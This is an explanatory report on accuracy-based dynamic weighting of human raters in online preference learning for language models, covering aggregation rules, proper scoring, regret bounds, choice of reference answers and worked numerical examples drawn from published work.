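# Accuracy-based dynamic weighting of raters in online preference learning

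## How raters' choices train a model and why their weights might differ

Accuracy-based dynamic weighting is a proposed way of combining human judgments to train AI models. Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of model responses and say which is better, then train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. Usually each person's judgment counts the same. Under dynamic weighting, the system keeps a weight for each person, lowers it when their past judgments prove inaccurate, and gives people with low weights less influence over later training labels. This is meant to improve the labels and to penalize dishonest answers. "Online" preference learning means that judgments arrive in rounds and the model changes after each one. This report calls the people who judge "raters", though published work also calls them labelers, annotators, workers or experts.

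### From a comparison to a trained model

The parent technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name describes in three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how much people would like the response. Finally they adjust the language model to write responses that score highly, penalizing it for drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw.

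Raters compare responses because most people can say which of two paragraphs they prefer, but few could give a paragraph a meaningful score.

In each round of training, the current model writes two responses to each prompt in a batch. Raters say which response in each pair is better, and the system combines their answers into a label. Training on these labels produces an updated model, which writes the responses for the next round. The rounds repeat because models differ in how they write, and Lambert explains that comparisons of a model's own recent output train it better than comparisons of other models' output. Data vendors therefore deliver in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a typical contract. If the same raters stay on, the system accumulates the record of each rater that it needs to compute their weights.

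The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

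A trainer can also skip the reward model, which removes a stage of engineering. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, scores a response using the language model's own probabilities. The score is high if the model in training is more likely to write the response than the starting model was. Training on the comparisons then raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, this leaves open whose preferences count, since DPO learns from the same pooled labels.

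### Turning several reports into one label

When several raters judge the same pair, someone has to decide how to merge their answers. Majority vote is common. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe current practice as a plain average and write the general case as a weighted one:

label = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

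Each p is a rater's report, meaning the rater's stated probability that the first response is better. It may differ from the rater's belief, the probability the rater privately holds. Each w is a raw weight, which the system stores for that rater and multiplies by some factor after every round. A rater's weight share is their raw weight divided by the sum of all raw weights, and it is the rater's influence on the label.

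Suppose three raters judge one pair, and the system trusts Ines more than the other two because of her record.

| Rater | Report | Raw weight | Weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.9 | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Paul | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.5% |

With equal weights, the label is 0.47, slightly in favor of the second response. With the same answers from the raters but the weights in the table, it is 0.66, clearly in favor of the first. A reward model that fitted this one comparison exactly would score the first response 0.13 points lower than the second in the equal case and 0.67 points higher in the weighted case.

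Raw weight and weight share can move in different directions. If all three raw weights halve, every share stays the same. If Ines's raw weight falls from 1.0 to 0.9 while Paul's and Ruth's halve, her share rises to 75%. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) argues for this reason that share better measures what a person with a reputation to protect would care about.

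Real raters seldom state probabilities. They usually click a point on a scale from "first much better" to "second much better", and trainers often reduce the click to a choice between the two. The formula still works if a choice counts as a reported probability of 1 or 0, but then a rater who is 55% sure looks the same as one who is 99% sure. Much of the theory of honest reporting depends on knowing how sure the rater is.

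### Bad answers and honest disagreement

A rater can give a bad answer for at least three reasons. They may be careless, clicking without reading because they are tired. They may lack knowledge, reading two pieces of code attentively but missing the bug in one of them. Or they may deliberately misreport, choosing the second response when they think the first is better. Lowering a rater's weight suits some of these cases better than others. For example, someone who cannot judge code may be an excellent judge of poems, so a single weight for that rater will be wrong for one of the two tasks.

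Raters can also disagree honestly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters had judged each pair of responses. Raters split over the better response in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the split pairs to look for causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These causes are the researchers' own readings of small samples, and they agreed with one another only moderately,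 but the readings would have to be badly wrong for the disputes about length to be disputes about competence instead.

Even carefully selected raters disagree. OpenAI screened the people who produced training data for its 2022 instruction-following models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. One person's preference can also change with the setting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cautious answer that people want in a safety-critical field but dislike in casual conversation.

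A rater's departures from the others can be random or systematic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, applies this distinction to every source of disagreement it lists. Random slips tend to cancel out as more raters judge the same pair, but the effects of a shared misconception, a campaign of misreporting, or a consistent preference for short answers do not. These three can look alike in the data, though a preference for short answers is not a fault.

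Some answers reflect no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, then answered differently months later. They also describe raters who are consistent but interpret the question differently from one another, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Giving a rater a low weight is a milder form of removal, so a weighting rule can change what a model learns about harm and is not neutral data cleaning.

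### What a rater may want

Whether a lower weight deters misreporting depends on what the rater wants. Hao and Duan assume that raters want influence, which they measure as the sum of a rater's raw weights over all rounds. The website FiveThirtyEight similarly weighted pollsters by past performance and published the ratings, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) note in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* that a pollster could lose business over a poor rating. They also cite weather forecasters who announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%, because the public resents unexpected rain. A penalty for inaccuracy would deter these forecasters only if it outweighed the public's approval.

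Other raters want to earn money or finish quickly. If a company pays a fixed sum per comparison and never reveals the weights, a rater who clicks at random loses nothing when their weight falls. Weighting can discourage carelessness only if it affects raters' earnings or access to work.

The hardest case is a rater who wants the finished model to hold particular views. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider such raters more realistic than raters who only want to move an estimate. They prove that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, almost completely ruin the result of an existing training method. In their example, the rater feigns a strong preference about a feature of the responses that no rater really cares about, and the training method follows it. The theorem does not establish how often raters try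 this. A rater with this aim might also accept a lower weight later in exchange for swaying an important label now.

Some evidence suggests that people behave differently when they know they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a small sum and the other accepts or refuses. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI refused unfair offers more often, even though refusing cost them money. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the stakes were a few dollars, according to Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), where the researchers worked. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool warns in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that people may not have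 been thinking about future consequences at all. The game also differs from rating chatbot responses. Still, the results make it harder to assume that people answer a training question as they would any other.

### Measuring error and honesty

Systems that lower a rater's weight for inaccuracy usually measure inaccuracy by squared loss, the squared difference between the rater's report and the reference answer. The reference answer is whatever the system scores the rater against, coded 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. If the reference answer for the pair in the table is 1, Ines's report of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 and Ruth's report of 0.2 has a loss of 0.64. Hao and Duan propose shrinking each raw weight in proportion to the rater's average squared loss in the round.

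Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the single best rater, who can be identified only afterwards. If the combined labels accumulate a loss of 20 over 100 comparisons and the best rater's own reports accumulate 15, the regret is 5, or 0.05 per comparison. Designers look for rules under which the average regret per comparison shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. Regret measures only relative performance, so if the best rater is poor, a system with no regret is just as poor.

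A mechanism is truthful if no rater expects to gain from misreporting, by the measure the rater cares about. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that raters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. For example, if a rater believes there is a 70% chance that the reference answer will favor the first response, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared loss of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1.0 raises it to 0.30. The plain distance between report and answer is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the same rater expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.0, and so does better by exaggerating.

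The last words of the definition matter because a rule can reward honesty in raw weight and still let a rater gain weight share by misreporting, as Freeman and colleagues show. A rater who cares only about the finished model's views may misreport even when honesty would earn more of both.

### Accuracy without a right answer

All these measures need a reference answer, but a preference may not have one. Lambert gives the example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. Even on factual prompts, raters only pick the better of two responses, and both may be wrong. As early as 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

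Squared loss does not reflect any of this. If Ruth gave the first response a 0.2 because she prefers short answers, and the reference answer comes from people who prefer long ones, she takes the same loss of 0.64 as someone who gave it a 0.2 without reading, and her weight falls by the same amount. Hao and Duan use the response that customers turn out to prefer once the model is in use as the reference answer. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method, works without an answer key by estimating the hidden true labels and each rater's error rates together. Both approaches treat each comparison as having one right answer. If 60% of customers prefer the long response, then 0.6 is an excellent forecast of what a randomly chosen customer will say. Ruth could give that forecast without changing her taste if she had been told to predict customers' preferences rather than report her own.

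## Choosing what a rater's answers are checked against

Whether Ruth deserves her low score depends on what the company asked her to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can have. Under extension, raters try to answer as the system's designers would. Under evidence, they supply information that the designers lack, which may be about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Under authority, raters act as a small group that represents the public, and the designers accept the group's decisions because of who made them, even when the designers disagree.

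Scoring accuracy makes sense for extension, where a rater is wrong if the designers disagree, and for evidence about facts, but not for authority, because a vote cannot be inaccurate. For evidence about opinion, it depends on the rater's role. Coyne notes that a rater can supply such evidence either by being a good judge of what other people think or by belonging to a representative sample of them. A survey can show that a rater misjudged other people's opinions, but not that a member of the sample was wrong about their own, and lowering that member's weight makes the sample less representative.

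Raters need instructions that specify which job to do. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for extension, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for evidence about opinion. Coyne finds that many instructions ask only whether a response is helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves raters to guess whose standard to apply. If a company then scores everyone against one reference answer, some of the errors it counts will come from raters who interpreted the question differently.

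### Outcomes that arrive later

Hao and Duan (2024) score raters against customers' later preferences. A business probably cares most about these preferences, but they arrive only after the company has released each round's model. The company also needs a customer verdict on every pair the raters judged. Chatbot customers normally see one response at a time, so the company would have to show some of them both responses in a pair.

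The theory also assumes that each rater's own preference matches their forecast of what customers will prefer. A rater whose preference for the first response is 0.8 must believe there is an 80% chance that customers will prefer it too. Someone who knows that their taste is unusual does not fit this assumption. Their rating will count for less if they report their taste, and if they report a forecast instead, the company never learns their taste. The paper's simulations could not test the assumption, because Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random.

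Raters could also take shortcuts. If customers tend to favor long responses, a rater can earn a decent score by always picking the longer one without reading either. The rater may honestly expect customers to prefer it, but the company isn't getting the careful reading it pays for.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, keep the same rule for updating weights but replace customers' preferences with checkable facts. One of their example prompts asks whether traffic data indicate congestion on a route between 5:20 and 5:40 PM, and another asks whether a radio channel is idle. The two responses to each prompt give opposite answers, so exactly one is right. The reference answer for traffic comes from nearly 40,000 detectors under California's roads, whose data reach outside companies only after a delay. The reference answer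 for radio comes from the acknowledgment signals that follow a transmission, or from databases of channel use.

In Coyne's terms, the raters now give evidence about facts rather than preferences. This repairs the weak assumption of the 2024 paper, since a driver who reports 0.8 can mean an 80% chance of congestion. It also greatly narrows the range of tasks. Hao and Duan say that such checks are unavailable for generic crowdsourcing on sites like Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid to do small online tasks. Most of what chatbot raters judge, such as tone or helpfulness, can't be checked this way either. In the 2026 paper's experiment, which is far from chatbot rating, Hao and Duan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to say whether radio channels were busy. The "raters" were probability estimates based on radio measurements, not people's opinions.

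Even a factual check can be wrong, for example when a road detector fails. Hao and Duan prove that if each reference answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and these errors are independent of the raters' reports and of each other, then a rater's best report differs from their belief by at most ε. A rater who is 90% sure, and who knows that 10% of reference answers are flipped, does best by reporting 82%. The proof does not cover errors by customers who regularly believe confident but false responses, because those errors are predictable and a rater can learn to match them.

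A company that will eventually know every answer may not need raters, since it could wait and train on the outcomes. Raters are useful in the traffic example because they can report before the detector data arrive. In other cases, checking is worthwhile mainly if the company can check a small part of each rater's work and use the results to decide how much to trust the rest.

### Expert answers and hidden test questions

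The usual way to check a sample is to have an expert or senior rater judge some of the same pairs. This takes expert time but adds little delay. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how large the sample must be. In their model, a rater judges some share of the comparisons carefully and answers the rest by coin flip, and the company wants to know whether that share is high enough. They assumed the best possible test, which could even use the true proportion of people who prefer each response. On three of four public preference datasets, that test still needed roughly 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater to make the chance of misjudging the rater reasonably low.

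The reason is that many pairs are close calls. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer the first response, and the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing it. A careful rater will agree with the expert 52% of the time, and a rater who flips coins will agree 50%. Telling these two raters apart takes thousands of such pairs. If both figures are 95%, the careful rater agrees about 90% of the time, and far fewer pairs are needed. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

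To review a rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to recheck a few hundred of those pairs every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check them.

Hidden test questions are cheaper. Experts settle the answers to a small set of questions once, and the company mixes those questions into everyone's work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports a trial with 90 raters hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each rater judged nine pairs, two of which were test questions, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Half of the raters got realistic test questions and half got "instructed" ones, a survey-research term for items that tell the respondent which option to choose. In both groups, raters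 who passed were more accurate on the other seven pairs than raters who failed, but the realistic questions better separated good raters from bad ones.

The trial was small, and two questions are a weak test because a rater who clicks at random passes both a quarter of the time. With ten questions, the chance of passing them all is about one in a thousand. But adding questions costs more and gives raters more opportunities to recognize them, share the answers, and make an effort only on the questions used to check them.

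A fair test question also needs an answer that any competent rater would give. It can therefore reveal carelessness or ignorance, but it is a poor measure of a rater's judgment on close calls. If the designers instead include close calls and mark their own choice as correct, they are testing whether raters share their taste. That is appropriate for extension, but for raters hired to represent the public, Coyne advises against scoring by the designers' labels at all.

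### Pairs written by a stronger and a weaker model

A company can also have a strong model write one response and a weaker model write the other, so that it knows roughly how often each should win. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, designed such a system for ordinary chatbot users, who occasionally see two responses to their own question and are asked to click the better one. Hidden test questions are impractical here because the users write the prompts.

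The company first estimates how often attentive people prefer the stronger model's response. Cai and Li think that a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts are enough for this. An attentive user should choose the stronger model at about that rate, while a user who clicks at random should choose it half the time:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + a(m − 1/2)

Here m is the rate at which attentive people pick the stronger model, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If m is 0.9, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 picks the stronger model 70% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then estimates each user's level from their clicks. The company needs outside information about m because different combinations of m and a can produce the same clicks. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could have an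 attentiveness of 1 if m is 0.6, or 0.2 if m is 1.

Cai and Li tested the system on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. When a simulated user was attentive, they chose the response that a reward model scored higher, and otherwise they chose at random. The researchers then trained a model by DPO twice, once on everyone's choices and once without the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, for three pairs of response-writing models. The last column shows the win rate that filtering would achieve if the company knew each user's true attentiveness.

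| How often the first model beats the second (m) | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered by estimate | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped by four to six points when one model was better than the other and did not help when the company used the same model twice, as the formula predicts. A moderate gap between the models worked as well as a very large one. Cai and Li suggest that a very large gap has a drawback, because earlier work found that very poor rejected responses made DPO less effective.

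These results are of little use for judging how the method handles honest disagreement, because all the simulated users had preferences that matched the reward model. If the weaker model writes shorter responses, a real user who shares Ruth's preference for short responses might pick the stronger model less than half the time, and the system would class them as inattentive. The method needs few resources and does not require any single comparison to have a right answer, but it assumes that attentive users agree on which model is better overall.

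Judging a user also takes dozens of choices, and a user could earn a good score by learning to recognize the stronger model's style. Few users would bother at present, but Cai and Li propose rewarding attentive users with credits or badges, which would give users a reason to learn it.

### The rater's own earlier answers

Liu and colleagues prefer to check each rater's consistency instead of comparing raters with one another. The company gives a rater some of the same pairs twice and counts how often the two answers match. The only cost is paying for the repeats, and the only delay is the wait before repeating a pair. In the researchers' model, a careful rater gives the same answer almost every time, even on close calls. If careful answers match 99% of the time, a rater who is careful on only 80% of pairs will match on about 89% of repeats. A hundred repeats would usually be enough to distinguish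 that rater from one who is always careful.

The weakness of repeating questions is the assumption that careful people rarely change their minds. The 99% figure comes from the researchers' simulations of pay, not from observing raters, although they report similar results for other values. The survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues draw on suggests that people without a settled opinion often answer differently the second time, and these people may be trying hard. Repeats are also easy to game. A rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent, and so is one who always misreports in the same direction. Checking consistency can therefore reveal random clicking, but it doesn't protect against the deliberate misreporting that dynamic weighting is supposed to deter.

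The quality of checks also affects how well pay motivates raters. Liu and colleagues compared two contracts for a risk-averse rater: a fixed bonus for passing a review, and pay that rises in proportion to the share of checked answers that pass. They measured how far each contract falls short of the ideal case, in which the company can see the rater's effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checked answers cuts this shortfall to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. No contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay. Both contracts work worse when checks are less informative, so a company that scores close calls against an expert needs many more checks to motivate its raters equally well.

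Liu and colleagues also reject judging raters by how well the finished model performs. Developers pool many raters' answers, often mix in AI-generated data, and evaluate the model on dozens of measures, so they cannot trace good or bad performance back to one rater.

### Matching the check to the task

Two other sources of reference answers, the other raters and a reward model, are fast and cheap but add no outside information. Checking raters against each other measures agreement with the majority, and Hao and Duan prove that under one common method a rater can gain weight by giving the answer they expect most others to give. A reward model can score any pair instantly, but checking against it measures how closely a rater's choices match those of the raters who trained it, and a rater can do well by learning which features the model scores highly.

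Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality of a response, since one response can raise questions of fact, tone and politics at once. The designers may decide on tone because the product is theirs, while the public has a better claim to decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. A single weight per rater would combine scores that measure different things. The table applies Coyne's roles to the reference answers discussed above.

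| Kind of task | Raters' role | Defensible reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that come to light later, such as congestion | Evidence about a fact | The recorded outcome |
| Facts that specialists can check now, such as a medication dose | Evidence about a fact | Specialists' answers on a sample of pairs |
| Company style or policy | Extension | The designers' answers, as hidden test questions |
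| Predicting what customers or a community prefer | Evidence about opinion | A survey or customers' later choices |
| Reporting one's own taste as part of a sample | Evidence about opinion | None for accuracy; repeated pairs and obvious test questions can catch random clicking |
| Political controversies | Authority | None for accuracy; the same checks for random clicking |

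## Adjusting weights once the right answer is known

When a task has a defensible reference answer, the company still needs a rule for turning each rater's errors into a weight. Hao and Duan proposed one in 2024 and kept it in their 2026 paper. The rule works in rounds, each with three stages.

In the first, every rater reports probabilities for the same batch of pairs. In the second, the system merges the reports using the current weights and trains the model by DPO. The third begins when the reference answers arrive. The system works out each rater's squared loss on every prompt, takes the average over the batch, and updates the rater's raw weight:

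new raw weight = old raw weight × (1 − α × mean squared loss)

Every rater starts with a raw weight of 1, and the step size, α, sets how much errors reduce that weight. A rater with no errors keeps their raw weight and everyone else loses some, so raw weights never rise. Raters gain influence only when others lose weight faster. Because the rule averages losses over the batch, a rater can lose at most a fraction α of their weight in one round, regardless of batch size.

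With 50 raters and 20 prompts, Hao and Duan count about 4,000 arithmetic operations per round for the rule's merging and reweighting, which is negligible next to training the model.

The update rule comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of computer science that studies how to combine several advisers' forecasts when nobody knows in advance which adviser is best. The rule multiplies an adviser's weight by one minus the step size times the loss. In 2017 Roughgarden and Schrijvers called this the most common way to update advisers' weights, and they showed that, with squared loss, honest reports maximize an adviser's expected raw weight. Hao and Duan's contribution was to apply the rule to the labels that train a language model. A similar rule called Hedge multiplies the weight by e^(−α × loss) instead, where α is the step size. For a loss of 0.64 and a step size of 0.099, Hedge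 multiplies a weight by 0.939 and Hao and Duan's rule multiplies it by 0.937, but they reject Hedge because a rater can gain weight under it by exaggerating.

### A worked round

Hao and Duan recommend this step size for N raters and T rounds:

α = (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T)

Suppose Ines, Paul and Ruth start a 100-round project with equal weights. With N = 3 and T = 100, α is about 0.099. For simplicity, the first round has one pair, and its reference answer turns out to be 1.

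| Rater | Report | Squared loss | New raw weight | New weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 34.2% |
| Paul | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.984 | 33.7% |
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.937 | 32.1% |

The label for this pair is the plain average, 0.57, because the weights were still equal when the system merged the reports. The new weights apply from the next round, but they make little difference so far. Although Ruth was badly wrong, she lost just over one percentage point of influence.

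The next table shows how these differences compound if each rater's mean loss stays the same in every round. The last column gives the label the system would produce if the three raters again reported 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Rounds completed | Ines's share | Paul's share | Ruth's share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 41.9% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 0.79 |
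| 100 | 81.6% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.84 |

The ratio between two raters' weights is roughly e^(α × the difference in their total losses). After 100 rounds, Paul's total loss is 15 higher than Ines's, so Ines has a little over four times Paul's weight. Only the totals matter, so a bad round reduces a rater's weight by the same proportion whether it comes in the first week or the last. Early losses still lower a rater's weight at the end of the project, even if the rater has since become more careful.

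In a simulation with five raters, 500 rounds and 20 prompts per round, Hao and Duan found that the most accurate rater ended with over 90% of the weight. This was an easy case because the best rater's reports were within 0.1 of the right answer, while the next best rater's were off by about 0.5, which is no better than always answering "50%". If two good raters had mean losses of 0.20 and 0.22, the better one would have only about 1.7 times the other's weight after 500 rounds.

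### Choosing the step size

A small step size makes the weights adjust slowly. With α at 0.01, Ines would need all 100 rounds to reach 42% of the weight, a share she reaches in about ten rounds at the recommended 0.099.

A large step size makes the weights depend too much on luck. Suppose Ines is justifiably 90% sure of an answer, so she still has a one in ten chance of being wrong. In a round with one pair, being wrong reduces her raw weight by 8% when α is 0.099 and by 32% when α is 0.4. A few such misses close together could shift most of her influence to a worse rater who happened to be lucky.

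Hao and Duan prove that the system's regret is at most (ln N)/α + 9αT/8. The first term reflects slow learning and falls as α rises, while the second reflects overreaction and grows with α. The recommended formula sets α so that the two terms are equal, which minimizes their sum.

The step size α rises with the number of raters. Hao and Duan reason that a larger pool may contain a more accurate rater, so it is worth dropping the poor ones sooner. α falls with the number of rounds, because a longer project has time to gather more evidence. The number of raters has a much weaker effect than the number of rounds. Going from 3 raters to 100 in a 100-round project only doubles α, from 0.099 to 0.20, while going from 100 rounds to 10,000 with three raters cuts it to a tenth.

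The formula for the step size doesn't account for batch size. Because its guarantee covers the worst possible sequence of answers, it gives a small step even when a round contains hundreds of prompts and the effects of chance mostly average out. A company with large batches may do better with a larger step.

The proof also requires α to be below 1/2, so it doesn't cover very short projects. With 50 raters, the formula gives an α below 1/2 only if there are at least 14 rounds. The typical data contract that Lambert describes, with weekly batches over about six weeks, would have too few. The company could update the weights daily, but only if reference answers also arrived daily.

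### New raters

A rule that never forgets could shut out good raters who join late. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper addresses this with a limit on how long a better newcomer needs to overtake an established rater:

rounds needed ≤ ln(established rater's weight / newcomer's weight) / (α × Δ), rounded up

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the two raters' expected losses in any round after the newcomer arrives. Suppose the established rater has a raw weight of 0.9 and the newcomer starts at 0.3, with α at 0.099. If the newcomer's loss is lower by 0.63, the gap between Ines and Ruth, the newcomer takes at most 18 rounds to overtake the established rater. If it is lower by 0.15, the gap between Ines and Paul, the newcomer takes at most 75 rounds.

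Hao and Duan stress that a large head start matters little, because the formula contains only the logarithm of the ratio. A lead of nine to one takes about twice as long to overcome as a lead of three to one. But with the smaller gap in accuracy, overcoming the nine-to-one lead takes 149 rounds, and the project lasts only 100. The limit also applies to expected raw weight, so an unlucky newcomer may need longer, and it assumes that the newcomer is better in every round. Hao and Duan cite their simulations as evidence that the rule adapts quickly, but all the raters in those simulations started together with equal weights.

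The result assumes that the newcomer starts with less weight than the established rater, so the company has to set the starting weight accordingly. If newcomers started at 1, as everyone does in the first round, they would have more weight than anyone who had ever made an error. Someone who joined Ines, Paul and Ruth after 50 rounds would get 41% of the influence before answering any questions, and Ruth could escape her record by opening a new account. Starting newcomers at the average raw weight, about 0.48 here, would give the fourth rater a quarter of the influence.

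### Wrong reference answers

Random errors in the reference answers give raters a reason to move their reports slightly toward 50%. In the earlier example, a rater who is 90% sure does best to report 82%. Hao and Duan's general formula for the best report is (1 − 2ε) × belief + ε, where ε is the probability that a reference answer is wrong. Raters gain little from this adjustment. At a step size of 0.099, it improves the example rater's expected raw weight by less than a tenth of a percent per round.

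The damage to the labels could be larger. The proof allows average regret per round to rise by up to 2ε, and this allowance does not shrink as the rounds go on. When 10% of answers are wrong, the allowance is 0.2, which is more than the difference between Ines's loss and Paul's. The typical harm may be much smaller, but the guarantee gives little assurance that the system can still distinguish a good rater from a mediocre one.

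The worked example suggests that weighting can still separate more accurate raters from less accurate ones when some reference answers are wrong, but more slowly. If the system flips 10% of the reference answers at random, Ines's expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and Paul's from 0.16 to 0.18. Ines's loss is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09, so separating the two takes about 1.7 times as many rounds.

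### Consulting one rater per round

Asking every rater about every prompt is expensive. In the mobile applications Hao and Duan consider, it also delays each update and drains phone batteries. Their 2026 paper therefore includes a variant in which the system consults one rater per round and uses that rater's reports as the labels.

The system draws a rater at random, with probability equal to that rater's share of the total weight. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) notes that this is a common way to use weights in prediction with expert advice. Random selection creates a problem for the update because the system observes only the chosen rater's errors. Under the ordinary rule, raters chosen often would lose weight often, even if they were good, while the others would lose nothing.

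The usual remedy is to divide the loss by the probability of being chosen. A rater with a 50% chance has each loss counted double, and a rater with a 10% chance has it counted ten times. Over many rounds, everyone's counted loss then averages out to their true loss. Hao and Duan's version stores a score for each rater alongside the raw weight, starting at 1. When the system draws a rater whose selection probability is s, it makes two updates:

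new score = old score × (1 − α × (loss / s) × (1 − α / s))

new raw weight = (1 − β) × new score + β

The other raters keep their scores and raw weights. The settings are α = √(ln N / (7NT)) and β = 2αN.

The second line sets a floor of β on every raw weight, so no rater's chance of selection can fall below β/N. The floor is necessary partly because a rater with almost no chance of selection could never show that they had improved. It also keeps the weights valid. Freeman and colleagues, whose earlier design also consults one rater per round, point out that without a floor the counted losses have no upper limit and can push the weights outside the valid range. In Hao and Duan's version, if s fell below α, the factor (1 − α/s) would also turn negative and the system would reward errors. The floor keeps s at 2α or more, so a single draw can never cut a score by more than a quarter.

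Freeman and colleagues instead set a minimum on each rater's chance of being drawn. Their system usually picks a rater with probability equal to that rater's share of the total weight, but it sometimes gives all raters an equal chance, and raters cannot influence those draws.

The factor (1 − α/s) has the same form as a correction that Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, added to Freeman and colleagues' design. They explain that multiplying by one minus the step size times the loss is a straight-line approximation to Hedge's exponential curve. The approximation is close for small losses but poor for the large ones that division produces, and the correction removes most of the error. It lowers the worst-case growth of regret in Freeman and colleagues' design from T^(2/3) to roughly √T. Zimmert and Marinov also offer a rule without division, which subtracts the chosen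 rater's unadjusted loss and then redistributes the lost share in proportion to the squares of everyone's shares. This compensates the raters whom the system consults most.

Consulting one rater at a time makes learning much slower. In Hao and Duan's simulation with five raters, the best rater had nearly an 80% chance of selection after 2,500 rounds. When all five reported, that rater had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. Part of the shortfall comes from guaranteeing every rater a minimum chance of selection. With these settings, the minimum is 0.86%, or about one draw in 117 rounds, and the raw weights reserved for the other four raters cap the best rater's chance at 85%. Large pools also need long projects because the proof requires β to be at most 1/2, which for 50 raters means at least about 450 rounds.

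### What the designer must settle in advance

Both versions of the rule leave the company with several decisions to make before the first round.

- The number of rounds. The step size depends on T, and a company may not know how long a project will last. For a closely related update, Freeman and colleagues suggest the "doubling trick": guess a length, and if the project outlasts the guess, double it and start again with a smaller step. This raises the regret guarantee only by a constant factor, but in its usual form it also resets everyone to equal weights, which discards the records of known bad raters.

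- How raters answer. The rule expects probabilities. With plain choices coded as 1 or 0, the mean squared loss becomes the proportion of wrong choices, and a rater who was 55% sure and turns out to be wrong takes a loss of 1 instead of 0.30. Other systems use votes from the start. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), people accept or reject a proposed category for a product, and the system updates their weights after each item according to whether they agreed with the weighted consensus.

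- When the reference answers arrive. Hao and Duan assume that the system can verify every prompt by the end of the round. If some answers come later, the system can still apply the penalty when they do, since the order of the updates does not affect the final raw weights. In the meantime, however, the model will have trained on labels made with outdated weights.

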